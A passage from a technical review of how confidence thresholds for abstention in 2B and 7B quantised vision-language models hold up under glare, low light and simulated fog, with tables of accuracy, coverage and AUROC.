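| | severe glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

Under severe glare, the 2B model answered 65 of the 100 photographs and got 12 of them wrong. Its error rate among the answers it gave rose from about 2% to 18%, although the threshold had not changed. The 7B model abstained more often, answering 44 photographs and getting all of them right.

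In severe low light, the 2B model was wrong on 41 photographs, and the threshold stopped about 35 of those answers. The threshold made the 7B model safer but reduced its coverage. That model was right on 80 photographs in the same conditions but gave only 39 answers, so the system withheld about half of its correct answers.

Ferdous attributes the difference between the models to their AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.98. But good ranking within one condition is not enough for a threshold to transfer to another. Suppose a model gives right answers a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85 on clean images, so a threshold of 0.90 separates them. If glare raises these values to 0.99 and 0.93, AUROC is still 1, but every wrong answer passes the threshold. The confidence of wrong answers must also stay below the threshold when the images change, as it did in the 7B model.

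The published threshold results compare two model sizes at the same precision and include no 16-bit 2B model, so they do not show whether quantisation caused the 2B model's errors to pass the threshold. The 16-bit version ranked its answers better on average and might have let fewer errors through, but confirming this would require testing it with the same threshold procedure.

The 7B model's record of no errors is also based on few answers. If a model answers 44 questions correctly out of 44, its true error rate could still be as high as 6 or 7% at the 95% confidence level. That is enough evidence to call the 7B model safer than the 2B model under glare, but far too little to guarantee a 1% error rate. The test was also favourable because the degraded images were copies of the photographs used to set the threshold, whereas a real system would face new subjects as well as worse light.

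### More weights or more bits

When memory is limited, an engineer can choose a small model at high precision or a larger one at low precision. Two billion weights at 16 bits take 4 GB, about as much as seven billion at 4 bits. Ferdous recommends the larger quantised model, which was better on both accuracy and ranking.

The 7B model's advantage over the 2B model in NF4 was largest on the most degraded images. It was 21 points more accurate in severe low light and 13 points more accurate under severe glare and severe compression. In the other conditions the difference was at most 5 points. When the 7B model used token probability to decide which inputs to answer, it could answer about 80% of all inputs with almost no errors.

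The lack of a 16-bit 7B model is a bigger problem for measuring the effect of quantisation than for making this choice. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so quantisation can have lowered the 7B model's average by at most 0.02, whereas the 2B model's fell by 0.15. The 7B model's loss may be this small partly because the test was easy. On the harder questions of VQAv2, Kurz and colleagues found that quantising Qwen2-VL-7B to 4 bits reduced its coverage at 1% risk by 1.5 to 3.1 points. This small loss supports the same recommendation.

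However, Ferdous's stated budget is a 16 GB graphics card, and all three versions leave much of that memory unused. A 7B model at 8 bits should also fit, since Rehman and Shafique needed 9.33 GiB for the slightly larger Qwen3-VL-8B. It would be a natural choice for such a card because 8-bit rounding did almost no harm in the tests by Kurz and colleagues. The comparison between 2B at 16 bits and 7B at 4 bits is more useful for devices with about 6 GB.

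The evidence for the recommendation is also narrow. With about 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones per condition, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.09. Averaging over the 19 conditions reduces this uncertainty less than averaging over 19 independent samples would, because every condition uses the same photographs. Choosing among four options is easier than answering an open question, and none of the options lets the model say that the dish is unrecognisable. The tests also cover only two sizes of one model family, so they do not show how far the advice extends, for example whether a 7B model at 3 bits would still beat a 2B model at 8 bits.

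### When the image shows almost nothing

The 7B model still answered 80% of questions correctly on Ferdous's worst photographs. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, went further and added simulated fog until the images contained no useful information. They tested five newer models with 2 to 5 billion weights, all at 16 bits, so their study shows how extreme degradation affects confidence in unquantised models.

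They measured the fog by visibility $V$, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. An object at distance $z$ keeps the share

$$t = e^{-3.912\,z/V},$$

where 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50. An object 10 metres away keeps 53% of its contrast when visibility is 62.5 metres, 8% at 15.6 metres and less than 1% at 7.8 metres.

Each of the 1,000 photographs had a red box around one object, and the model had to name the object from four options. In separate runs, a fifth option let it decline. Fauzan and Surya worded this option either as "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or as "I don't know". These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B:

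| Visibility | Accuracy | Confidence from token probability | Stated confidence | Chose "I cannot tell…" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear image | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |

At the lowest visibility, the model was guessing, but its token probabilities still gave an average confidence of 0.81. On a plain grey image it was 0.82, so most of this confidence cannot come from the picture. The calculation rescales the probabilities of the four options to sum to 1, which can make confidence look higher. Three of the other four models behaved similarly. The fifth, SmolVLM2, became less confident as its accuracy fell, but it also chose "I cannot tell" for 96% of the clear images.

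A fixed confidence threshold would have failed badly in poor visibility. When visibility was 15.6 metres or less, in fog or in a similar underwater simulation, only 45% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. Confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.98 at 62.5 metres to 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53, close to chance, at 1.95 metres.

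Ordinary robustness tests can miss this failure. The five fog levels of ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, correspond to visibilities of about 55 to 110 metres. At those levels, all five models stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on clear images. A threshold could pass such a test and still fail in denser fog, and the same may be true of the threshold that worked for Ferdous's 7B model.

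An explicit option to decline worked better than confidence, but only with suitable wording and question types. At 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B declined 85% of the questions when the wording of the option included an unclear image and 53% when it was only "I don't know". With yes-or-no questions about the object in the box, the model almost never declined. In the densest fog, it answered "no" nearly every time. Its accuracy fell from 97% on clear images to 50% in that fog, while its average confidence rose from 0.98 to 1.00.

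High confidence on unreadable images already occurs at 16 bits, so it is not evidence that quantisation damaged the model. Repeating the experiment in NF4 would show whether quantisation makes it worse. The most informative range would be about 31 to 8 metres, where accuracy is falling but confidence still separates some right answers from wrong ones. The option to decline would also need testing, because Ferdous's quantised 2B model often failed to follow instructions about the format of its reply.
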